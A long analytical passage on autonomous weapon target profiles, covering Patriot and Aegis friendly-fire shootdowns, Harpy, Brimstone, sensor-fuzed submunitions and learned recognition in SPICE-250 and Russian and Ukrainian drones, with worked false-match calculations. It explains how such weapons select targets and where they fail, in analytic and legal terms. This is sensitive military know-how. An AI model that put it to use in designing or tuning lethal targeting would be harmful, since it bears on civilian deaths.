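Automatic classification was dangerous in 2003 because many friendly jets were in the same airspace, some of them flying in ways that fitted the profile. Neither shootdown involved a civilian aircraft, so the absence of civilians is not quite the right test of its safety.

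### After the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Its public summary recommends changes to Patriot but does not record which changes the army made. The task force wanted a protocol with more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better data links between air-defence systems. The Pentagon then planned to turn Patriot gradually into a more closely networked system called MEADS by about 2015, but decided in 2011 not to buy it.

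The British changes are easier to trace. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking IFF with a control authority after every take-off and modifying the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said that work on these recommendations and the board's own was under way by May 2004.

Some of the same faults contributed to another shootdown two decades later. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. Its crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles, shot one down as it was coming in to land on the carrier, and narrowly missed the other. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the navy's investigation that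 the ship's IFF equipment and data link had been unreliable, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

Unlike the Patriot inquiries, this investigation blamed the commander. It found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, although his team had failed to help him make sense of it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second launch. The navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

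## Harpy and Brimstone: munitions that search an area for a type of target

A Patriot crew at least has a track on its screen before anyone fires. Some munitions instead travel to an area their users may be unable to see and search it for a target. Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, can search for hours. Brimstone, a British missile built to destroy tanks, searches for about a minute at most. Sensor-fuzed submunitions, which artillery shells release over the battlefield, search for seconds.

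### How Harpy finds a radar

Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives on it and explodes. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing it in the 1980s to destroy the radars that air defences use to find and track aircraft. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel.

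Sari uses the manufacturer's description to explain how Harpy attacks. Before launch, the crew programs in the area where Harpy will loiter. The drone carries a library of radar signatures, which are signal features, such as frequency and pulse timing, that distinguish one type of radar from another. Harpy flies to the area and circles while its receiver picks up radar emissions and its computer compares them with the library. If an emission matches the signature of a known hostile air-defence system, Harpy dives on the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy abandons the dive and, according to Watts and Bode, goes back to circling.

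The crew launching a Harpy does not need to know where any radar is, or even whether there is one. IAI advertises this as an advantage. By contrast, an aircraft crew typically fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile at a radar they have already found, and the missile has only a short flight in which to reach it.

Watts and Bode give Harpy a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours, both from IAI. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from an American company that works with IAI, also mentions missions of up to nine hours. But a 2021 Brookings article that Sari cites describes Harpy as searching for two and a half hours and travelling more than 300 miles (about 480 km). The figures may refer to different versions, or one distance may be measured from the launcher and the other may be the total flown.

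The drone uses some of its flight time to reach the search area. For instance, a drone that could stay up for nine hours at 200 km an hour would take one hour to reach an area 200 km away and could then search for up to eight hours. The crew can program a newer version, Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or crash in a chosen place if it does not find its designated target.

A long search can be useful even if Harpy never strikes anything. Radar operators who know that one may be overhead can protect their radar by switching it off, but then they cannot use it to track aircraft, which may be all the attacker wanted. IAI designed a smaller version, Mini Harpy, partly to attack radars that transmit for only a few seconds at a time.

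The abort function therefore protects a radar that has gone silent, but not a civilian who walks up to one that is still transmitting. A human operator could notice the civilian, but only with a camera and a working link, and IAI sells Harpy as a "fire and forget" weapon. Its sister drone, Harop, has a camera and a link, so the operator can watch the video, select the target and call off the attack. Mini Harpy can work with or without an operator's control. When its radio receiver detects a radar, the operator can use its camera to inspect the target before approving a strike. Watts and Bode record that IAI also developed a data link for designating Harpy's targets remotely, so some versions of Harpy may give the operator more of a role than the advertising suggests.

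### Harpy over Pakistan in 2025

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but names no battle. The best public evidence comes from the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

On the morning of 8 May, India attacked radars and other air-defence systems at several places in Pakistan. The Indian government announced the attacks that day (Press Information Bureau, 2025) and said it had neutralised an air-defence system in Lahore. The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025) notes that India did not name the weapons it used. But the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by Christopher Clary, cites Indian press reports of a mix of Harpy and Harop drones. People in several parts of Pakistan found debris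 consistent with both, along with the remains of target drones that India had probably sent as decoys.

Pakistan acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment, and its officials said a civilian had died elsewhere. According to Layton's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, about 11 military sites were attacked that day, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 drones. India attacked four more air-defence sites the next night and said one drone had destroyed a radar.

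This makes it likely that India used Harpy in combat, but does not show that a Harpy selected any of the targets India hit. Harop drones flew in the same attacks, and an operator may have guided those to their targets. Debris can identify a drone but not who or what chose its target, so the reported casualties cannot be attributed to Harpy.

The results also seem modest for the number of drones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the ratio of air-defence systems neutralised to drones launched "almost negligible" on the public data. Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, says that Pakistan held its fire at first to hide its air defences, set out decoy radars, and waited for the drones to run low on endurance before shooting them down. His account is partisan, but the tactics fit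 how Harpy works, since it finds no match when a radar is silent and falsely matches a convincing decoy.

### Who is standing near the radar

A radar signal is better evidence of a lawful target than most of what a weapon can sense. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature and has to transmit to work, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Sari points out that the emission is the feature that defines the category, whereas other profiles rely on indirect indicators such as shape. He therefore considers the part of verification left to Harpy modest, since people have already decided that hostile radars of these types are lawful targets.

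The signal still identifies the type of radar but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, for example, so a library entry for an S-300 radar could match either side's radars. The user would have to leave that entry out or keep the weapon away from friendly radars.

A more serious limitation is that the signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings. A radar can emit the same signal in an empty field as beside a block of flats. Harpy would find a military objective in both places, so both attacks could satisfy the rule of distinction. But the attack beside the flats could be unlawful under the proportionality rule if the expected harm to the residents was excessive. India reported neutralising an air-defence system in Lahore, Pakistan's second most populous city.

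These surroundings can change during a search that lasts for hours. Many air-defence radars are mobile, so the crew may drive one from the field to the flats after Harpy's launch. People fleeing the fighting may take shelter near a radar that was isolated in the morning. Harpy's receiver cannot detect either change.

The military advantage can change too. Destroying a radar is worth a great deal if aircraft are about to fly within its reach. The radar's signal would match the target profile just as well if the aircraft had already returned to base or the commander had called off their mission, but the strike might then bring much less advantage and so justify less harm to civilians.

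Sari argues that nobody can judge proportionality without knowing the nature, function, location and immediate surroundings of the actual target. A user who launches a Harpy without knowing where the radars are lacks this information at activation, but can limit the uncertainty by choosing the area carefully. If Harpy can strike only within an uninhabited stretch of desert, the harm may be acceptable wherever the radar turns out to be. Over a city, the user would have to allow for a radar in a crowded street, and even a perfect signature library would not reduce that risk.

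### A missile for columns of tanks

Brimstone's original target profile was for vehicles. In the 1980s NATO countries wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of Warsaw Pact armoured vehicles an hour. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the Royal Air Force wanted a missile that a fast jet could release without the pilot or a ground observer having to keep a laser on each tank until impact. Britain cancelled the programme in 1990 and restarted it in 1992, after the Gulf War. The missile entered service in March 2005, long after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved.

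The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways of firing this first version. In the direct mode, the pilot designates a target before releasing the missile, so Brimstone is not an autonomous weapon when used this way.

The indirect mode is for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight. The crew programs the missile to search an area, known as a "kill box", and to identify, track and strike vehicles inside it. The missile's radar works at 94 gigahertz, a frequency high enough to produce a detailed image, and is relatively unaffected by rain, smoke and dust. Target recognition software then evaluates the image. Public descriptions of the missile do not include the conditions an image must meet to be recognised as a target.

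The interval between launch and strike is far shorter for Brimstone than for Harpy. The first version of Brimstone had a range of up to 20 km and flew faster than sound, so it would cover the full distance in about a minute. A civilian vehicle has little time to enter the kill box after launch, so the greater danger is that one is already there. An aircraft can carry 12 or more of the missiles, so a single attack can involve many separate matches with the target profile.

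This problem was smaller in the war the designers had in mind. A kill box drawn around an advancing armoured division would contain mostly military vehicles, and a vehicle struck by mistake would probably still belong to the enemy.

### Why British crews chose the target in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the insurgents had no tank columns and travelled among civilians in civilian vehicles. FlightGlobal reported that Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode had posed a challenge to military planners since the missile entered service. Defense Media Network explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each strike until impact, which ruled out a missile that found its own target.

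A sharper radar image might have distinguished buses from pickups, but it would not have shown whether a pickup belonged to an insurgent or a farmer. A crew might be able to tell by watching who got in and what they did.

The RAF therefore asked for a second way of guiding the missile. CSIS dates the urgent request to 2007, and Army Technology dates it to May 2008. Army Technology says the purpose was to reduce the risk of collateral damage. Engineers added a laser seeker to the missile's nose and kept the radar. Someone now points a laser at a chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. This Dual Mode Brimstone entered service in 2008, and the RAF first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

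The two seekers can also work together. Keeping a laser on a fast vehicle on a crowded road is hard, so the missile can use the laser to find the vehicle the crew has chosen and the radar to follow it. The radar then tracks a target that a person has selected rather than searching for one.

The RAF kept the older mode. MBDA's *2017 Brimstone Data Sheet* (2017) lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once alongside an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Its *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still includes fire-and-forget as one of three modes. The Afghan rules show that Britain judged this mode unacceptable in that setting, but not that it considered the mode unlawful, because rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation and can be stricter than the law.

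### Libya and Ukraine

Britain used the radar mode for a salvo in Libya in September 2011. NATO had located a large concentration of Muammar Gaddafi's armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the south. RAF Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones, whose radars guided them to separate targets. A British account quoted by Defense Media Network called this the first use of the technique in action. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and CSIS notes that there were no reports of collateral damage.

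The crews had authorised an attack on a known group of vehicles, a much narrower decision than sending missiles to search a district for any vehicle. They did not need to decide which missile would hit which vehicle. As long as the group stayed together and no civilians drove into it, almost any vehicle that matched the target profile would be one they had intended to hit.

British forces fired more than 120 Brimstones in Libya, with a reported success rate of 98 per cent. This is weak evidence for the vehicle profile because crews had guided most of the missiles with lasers, one at a time, so the figure mainly measures how often the missile hit what someone had pointed it at. The same limitation applies to trials of a later version, Brimstone 2, in which the RAF fired 11 missiles and missed once, at very short range, because the missile did not have enough time to acquire its target. Neither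 result shows how often the radar would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

Britain began supplying Brimstone to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian forces have launched it from lorries. Less is publicly known about how they guide it. A crew on the ground often cannot see a target several kilometres away, so either someone nearer has to mark it with a laser or the missile has to find it by radar. Russian armoured columns are also much closer to the targets Brimstone was designed for than pickups in Afghanistan were. Both points make it plausible that Ukrainian crews have used the radar mode, but they do not show how often, or whether the crews had already located the vehicles they fired at.

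### Submunitions that search for seconds

Sensor-fuzed submunitions search an area at most a few hundred metres across, much smaller than the area Harpy searches. The SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery shells each carry two of them and release them above the target area. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. When an object's heat and shape match the profile, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's thin roof.

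The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions, because they strike a wide area indiscriminately and because the ones that fail to explode remain dangerous for years. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the ban if it has all five of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
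- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

SMArt 155 and BONUS are built to meet these conditions. The American CBU-97 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an anti-tank weapon of the same Cold War generation as Brimstone, does not meet them because it releases 40 warheads. The United States has not joined the convention.

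Article 36 cites sensor-fuzed submunitions as an example of how the law already limits the number and active life of some weapons with target profiles. The last two conditions resemble the rules for self-destructing mines, but they require an electronic mechanism and give no 30-day allowance. They deal well with the danger that someone will find a submunition in a field years later.

The conditions do much less to prevent false matches. A submunition must be designed to engage a single target object, but the article does not require that object to be military or set a maximum false-match rate. A bus would count as a single target object. The limit of fewer than ten submunitions applies to each munition, not to the whole attack. If a battery fires 50 shells with two submunitions each, 100 submunitions will search for vehicles, and every shell can still meet the conditions. Whether the attack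 is lawful then depends largely on what else is in the area.

### An invented example of area, time and false matches

The effect of the area and length of the search can be worked out with invented figures. Suppose an area contains 5 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian lorries, and the weapon examines each of them once. It recognises 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the lorries for armoured vehicles.

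On average, the weapon would correctly match 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 targets and wrongly match 0.02 × 200 = 4 lorries. Nearly half of all matches would be lorries, although the weapon classifies 98 per cent of lorries correctly.

If the search area doubles and the added ground has as many lorries as the original but no armoured vehicles, there will be 8 false matches for the same 4.5 true ones, so 64 per cent of matches will be false. If the area stays the same but the false-match rate rises to 10 per cent, there will be 20 false matches, or 82 per cent of the total.

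Better information about where the armoured vehicles are can reduce false matches as much as a better profile can. If scouts find all five in one quarter of the area, and that quarter contains 50 of the lorries, a search confined to it would produce one false match on average. To get the same result over the whole area, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

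A weapon that loiters has a further problem, because civilians can arrive after activation. Suppose the area is clear of civilians at the start and an average of 6 lorries an hour then enter. With a 2 per cent false-match rate, the expected number of false matches after T hours is 0.02 × 6 × T. If the lorries arrive at random and independently, the chance of no false match is exp(−0.02 × 6 × T), so the chance of at least one is

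1 − exp(−0.02 × 6 × T).

The chance is about 2 per cent after ten minutes (T = 1/6) and about 30 per cent after three hours. The table shows how the chance changes if twice as many lorries enter, as they might in an area twice the size, or if the false-match rate is 10 per cent.

| Lorries entering per hour | False-match rate | Chance of at least one false match after 10 minutes | After 3 hours |
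|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| 12 | 2% | 4% | 51% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 83% |
| 12 | 10% | 18% | 97% |

A commander can also solve the formula for time to set a limit on the search. With 6 lorries an hour, keeping the chance of a false match below 5 per cent would mean ending the search after about 26 minutes if the false-match rate is 2 per cent, or about 5 minutes if it is 10 per cent. In a nine-hour search, as long as Harpy's advertised endurance, the chance of a false match would be 66 per cent even at the 2 per cent rate. Harpy would not match the lorries, because it responds only to radar signals.

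Doubling the area does not always double the traffic. If the area is a circle and lorries cross its edge evenly from all sides, doubling the area makes the edge only 41 per cent longer, so the chance after three hours would be about 40 per cent instead of 51. But if the larger area takes in a main road, traffic may increase to much more than double.

The calculation also assumes that the average rate of arrivals stays constant, that the weapon stays active throughout, and that it examines every lorry exactly once. A real sensor may pass over the same lorry several times, which raises the risk. A lorry that leaves before the sensor reaches it adds no risk.

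The least realistic assumption is probably that false matches are independent, because lorries of the same model tend to look alike to a sensor. If one lorry in 50 is of a model that always matches, and the other 49 never match, the average false-match rate is still 2 per cent. But a convoy of ten lorries of that model would produce ten false matches, and a day without any lorries of that model would produce none. A commander who knew only the average could not tell which to expect.

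The formula leaves out the armoured vehicles as well. If the weapon uses its only warhead on one of them in the first few minutes, it cannot hit lorries that arrive later. If the armoured vehicles have already left, the weapon will keep searching an area where only lorries can match its target profile.

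## Profiles learned from images: SPICE-250 and drones in Ukraine

Harpy's designers could list the radar signals it should attack, but a target's appearance in camera images is much harder to describe. A tank looks very different from the front, from above, in shadow or half behind a wall, and written conditions broad enough to cover all these views would also fit many lorries and tractors. Engineers therefore train software on example images to produce a learned profile.

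### From examples to a score

People collect thousands of images and label what each one shows. The software uses a very large set of adjustable weights to turn each image into a number, called its score. During training, a program changes the weights a little at a time until images labelled "tank" tend to get high scores and the rest low ones. Engineers then set a threshold t, and the weapon finds a match whenever the score s(x) of an image x satisfies s(x) ≥ t.

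An engineer can read the conditions of a written profile and ask what else would meet them. This is much harder with a learned profile, because people choose only the examples and labels, and the features the software learns from them are spread across millions of weights. If most of the tanks in the examples stood on mud and most of the lorries on tarmac, the software may have learned partly to recognise mud. Tests on similar pictures would not reveal this, but a test on a picture of a tractor in a wet field might.

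For Sari, the reliability of a match therefore depends on how well the learned features track whatever makes the object a lawful target.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

Raising the threshold has the same effect as tightening a written profile. The table uses invented figures for a weapon that examines 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles once each.

| Threshold | Tanks matched | Tanks missed | Civilian vehicles matched |
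|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 seems worthwhile, since it spares 50 civilian vehicles and excludes 15 tanks. Raising it again to 0.95 spares only nine more civilian vehicles and excludes another 30 tanks. If the software wrongly gives the last civilian vehicle a score of 0.97, a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude most of the tanks.

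Someone has to choose between these errors, and the law does not set a numerical threshold. Sari compares national military manuals and finds several standards. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". He thinks looking for one fixed level is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would pose. But until somebody reset its threshold, the weapon would apply the same one to a vehicle alone on a desert road and to a vehicle outside a school.

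### Why a score of 0.98 can be wrong

A score threshold of 0.5 does not mean "more likely than not", because a score is not the probability of being right, even if the software displays it as a percentage.

In one common design, the software divides 100 per cent among the types it has learned. Suppose it knows only tanks, lorries and cars, and an image produces raw outputs of 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for car. The usual formula gives a score for "tank" of

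e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 403 / 414 ≈ 0.98.

If the object is a combine harvester, the software still gives "tank" a score of 98 per cent, because "harvester" was not among the choices. The score means the image resembles the tanks in the examples far more than it resembles the lorries or cars.

Engineers can calibrate scores, which means correcting them against test results so that about 90 per cent of the test objects that score 0.9 are classified correctly. The calibration holds for conditions like those of the test, but it can fail when the season, the camera angle or the local vehicles change. It also fails when civilian vehicles make up a larger share of what passes under the sensor, for the same reason that lorries could account for most of the false matches in the earlier search example.

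### When conditions change

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting tool that was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own scores implied an accuracy of about 90 per cent. According to Defense One's report of his remarks, the tool had learned to find a single missile in images taken at an angle, but then had to find several missiles in images that another sensor took from almost directly above. Simpson called the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

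Requiring a minimum score would have given little protection, because the wrong answers also had high scores. However, the 25 per cent figure does not separate missed missiles from false matches, so it is a poor measure of the danger to civilians. A tool that misses most missiles is useless, but it is much less dangerous than one that mistakes other objects for missiles in places such as car parks.

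The software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in military imagery, also became much less accurate when conditions changed. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the software identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but less than 30 per cent of the time in snow. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do so 84 per cent of the time.

Both results are old for this field, and current software is probably much better, including in snow if someone has trained it on snow. But it still depends on its training examples. Since 2024, for instance, Russian crews have welded large metal shells over some tanks to protect them from drones, which makes them look more like barns than tanks. Software trained on ordinary tanks may miss them, and adding them to the examples risks producing a profile that also matches barns. Decoys cause the opposite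 problem, since a good inflatable tank looks like a real one in a photograph.

Bad conditions can also lead people to accept more false matches. If snow lowers the scores of real tanks, so that a threshold of 0.80 detects 30 of them instead of 80, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. The system then detects some of the missed tanks, but also matches civilian vehicles that the original threshold would have excluded.

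### SPICE-250 and the second target

SPICE-250 is a glide bomb made by Rafael, an Israeli arms company. It has a 75 kg warhead and a range of up to 100 km. C4ISRNET's *Israel’s Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) describes two separate uses of images. The bomb finds its way without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data. It also recognises moving vehicles using a learned profile, which draws on three-dimensional models of the target. This profile lets it tell a convoy it is pursuing from vehicles it has learned to ignore.

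In standard use, the crew chooses the target. Donald, in *Spice-250 Gets AI Update*, reports that the pilot assigns a target type as the aircraft approaches the release point. Sari, citing Rafael's description, adds that the pilot also allocates a particular target to each bomb. Without that second step, the bomb would be an autonomous weapon, but because the pilot has chosen the vehicle, the software only helps the bomb find and follow it.

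The difficult case is a bomb that cannot find its allocated vehicle. At an assumed 900 km/h, it would take nearly seven minutes to cover 100 km, long enough for a lorry to drive into a garage. C4ISRNET asked Gideon Weiss, a Rafael marketing executive, whether the bomb would then choose another target. He replied that this depended on the users' own policies and rules of engagement, as did the recognition probability they required. Automatic selection of a secondary target might be added in a later upgrade if customers showed enough interest. Sari, writing in 2026, still describes it as a possible future addition.

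With that feature, a person could choose one vehicle as the target when the bomb is released, and the bomb could then select what it hits by matching a target type. The crew could still intervene, because the bomb sends back video and accepts an order to abort or change target until a few seconds before impact. That requires a working link and someone watching the right screen. If an aircraft has released several bombs, the crew may have to monitor the last seconds of more than one at once.

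Rafael told C4ISRNET that flight tests had proved the recognition software robust, but the report gives no error rates. Weiss said that the better the training data represented the target, the more robust recognition would be. The limitation Simpson described also applies to this bomb.

### Holding a target that a pilot chose

Most of the artificial intelligence in Ukraine's attack drones has guided them to targets a pilot has chosen, rather than searching for targets itself. A pilot normally steers a small drone by radio, using the picture from its camera. The link often fails near the target, where the defenders have placed jammers, or when the drone drops behind a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks an object on the screen while the link still works. The software then locks on to the object's image and steers the drone into it, even if the object moves and the pilot has lost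 the picture. Like SPICE-250 in standard use, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a simple module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that soldiers attach to an ordinary drone. The module can also help the operator recognise objects before locking on. According to the military news site Trench Art, short-range drones began using the guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, credits the longer-range models with much of the damage to Russian supply lines more than 100 km away, because jamming does less to stop them.

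A pilot can decide to strike a target that only the software has detected. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Мартищенко's report for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, one person quoted praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it when the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who locks on to that square is in much the same position as the Patriot crew in 2003, who had the machine's label but no picture to check it against. Tracking software also commonly updates its record of what the target looks like as the view changes, and the lock can transfer to another vehicle that passes in front.

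### How jamming favours searching

Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen the target. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its pilot can recognise a lorry from 500 metres. If jamming starts 400 metres from the lorry, the pilot has already locked on, and the drone flies the last 13 seconds by itself. If jamming starts three kilometres away, the drone has 100 seconds left to fly without a pilot and no target to follow. In that time, a lorry moving at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 km.

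The attacker can send a drone to fixed coordinates to hit a building, but to hit a lorry, the drone would have to search on arrival for whatever matched its target profile. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, applies the same reasoning to long-range weapons. Without satellite links or a chain of relays, an army can strike distant objects only if it already knows their coordinates. A weapon that searches for targets on its own can also attack moving ones. The study concludes that Russia is deliberately moving towards such weapons.

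There are ways to keep a pilot in control of a drone despite jamming. Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, and both armies use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. But a cable limits range and can snag, and a network needs several drones in the right places.

The extra hardware for searching is also cheap. According to AIN, a computer the size of a credit card can navigate by images, and similar hardware can stay locked on a chosen target. More capable civilian modules, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can detect and classify possible targets. Once a drone carries such a module, removing the operator's confirmation is mostly a software decision.

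### From "not yet" to "likely fielded"

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems in early 2025 typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Nover's interview with Bondar about the report, gives Bondar's view that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

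By April 2026 she had reached a different conclusion about Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept developing its use despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. Observers also reported that the drones picked targets independently and used visual markings to fly as a group.

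The missing radio is strong evidence that no operator was steering the drone. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose its target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a radio either. Investigators need the software, or flights that fixed coordinates cannot explain, to show that the drone chose its target.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times interviewed Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its investigation. The officials and specialists believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that as it approached, its software searched for an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane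 tank, and selected that as the final target.

In this case, investigators could examine the software. They said the drone's computer was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. It had a camera but no antenna for an operator, so nobody could have stopped it after launch.

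Some of this has outside support. Reporters photographed Jetson Orin modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed their identity but denied selling them in Russia. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the account of its code comes from one side in the war. A Jetson module also proves little by itself. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August, where it could be used to navigate, to hold a chosen target or to search for one.

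The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching its target, so the deaths do not seem to have resulted from a false match. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have hit a propane tank at a city petrol station. Such a tank is not a military objective by nature, and better recognition would not have made it one. If the Ukrainian account is right, the main fault lay in what people had set the software to look for and where they sent the drone.

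Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so she may have meant the first deaths that investigators could tie to such a system. Neither drone's rate of false matches is known.

### What Ukraine's forces do

Ukraine is developing the same capability. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted in August 2026 that no deaths had been reported from those attacks.

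Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described using Bumblebee drones, made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the software picks out a particular target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack a pilot began, which is now routine, or that it finds the target by itself, which would make Bumblebee an autonomous weapon.

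Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that Ukrainian military officials say humans still decide on lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. The officials' statement is hard to reconcile with the tests in Crimea unless they regard tests as an exception or count the launch as the human decision. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss news site Watson, says that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a "test" two years earlier. If so, such attacks began well before either government acknowledged them, but one report is weak evidence for such a significant claim.

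### Profiles that change after activation

Software can also go on learning while it is in use, so a target profile may change between activation and strike. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose functioning can change in this way, because the user can no longer understand or predict what they will do. It considers them potentially indiscriminate by nature and wants governments to ban them, along with other unpredictable weapons.

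A commander who activates a weapon has made a judgement about one profile, in one area, for a certain time. A careful commander bases that judgement on tests of what the profile matches. Once the weapon has altered its weights, it is using a profile that nobody has tested, and it may strike things that the commander's decision did not cover.

The change could easily be for the worse. Nobody can label new images during the flight, so the software would probably have to treat its own matches as correct. If it mistook one lorry for a military vehicle, it would train on that error and become more likely to match the next lorry. A threshold that adjusted itself could do similar harm. In the table above, a weapon that found too few targets at 0.80 and lowered its threshold to 0.50 would produce six times as many false matches among the same civilian vehicles.

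Sari raises the same possibility for a weapon modelled on SPICE-250. If the software adjusts the features or the threshold by itself, it is hard to tell whether it is still applying the human decision about what counts as a target or making a new one. Rafael describes the bomb as learning its target's characteristics before the strike, and Weiss said that recordings from earlier launches would be used in later training. Rafael does not describe the software as making such adjustments by itself.

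Learning between launches is much safer, because people can test the new version before anyone uses it. But testing takes time, and Weiss also said that updates must be more agile than the enemy's efforts to hide or change appearance. An army that updates its profiles every week may be tempted to test them less thoroughly. Its commanders would also need to know that the version they are activating differs from the one whose results they saw last month.

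### Whether better recognition spares civilians

The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that automated target identification and guidance could reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible, because a weapon that can tell a tank from a bus should hit fewer buses than a shell fired at a map reference, and software does not get tired or frightened. A weapon that reliably reaches its target also causes fewer stray explosions.

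Ukraine provides some evidence for the last point. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes Bondar's finding that drones with these systems often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Each failed attempt can leave an armed drone on the ground, so about seven fewer per target could make a village much safer. But the figure measures drones used, not civilians harmed, and attacks may become more frequent if each one needs fewer drones. Pilots also still chose most of the targets at the time, so the figure is much stronger evidence for terminal guidance than for letting drones search for targets.

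The benefit also depends on what the user wants. An army that cares about civilians can set a high threshold and accept that it will miss some tanks. AIN expects Russia to choose differently, because large numbers of cheap weapons would make up for recognition software that was wrong 25 per cent of the time. That may be true for the attacker, who loses only a cheap drone when the software is wrong.

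## Profiles of people: sentry guns and the Kargu-2

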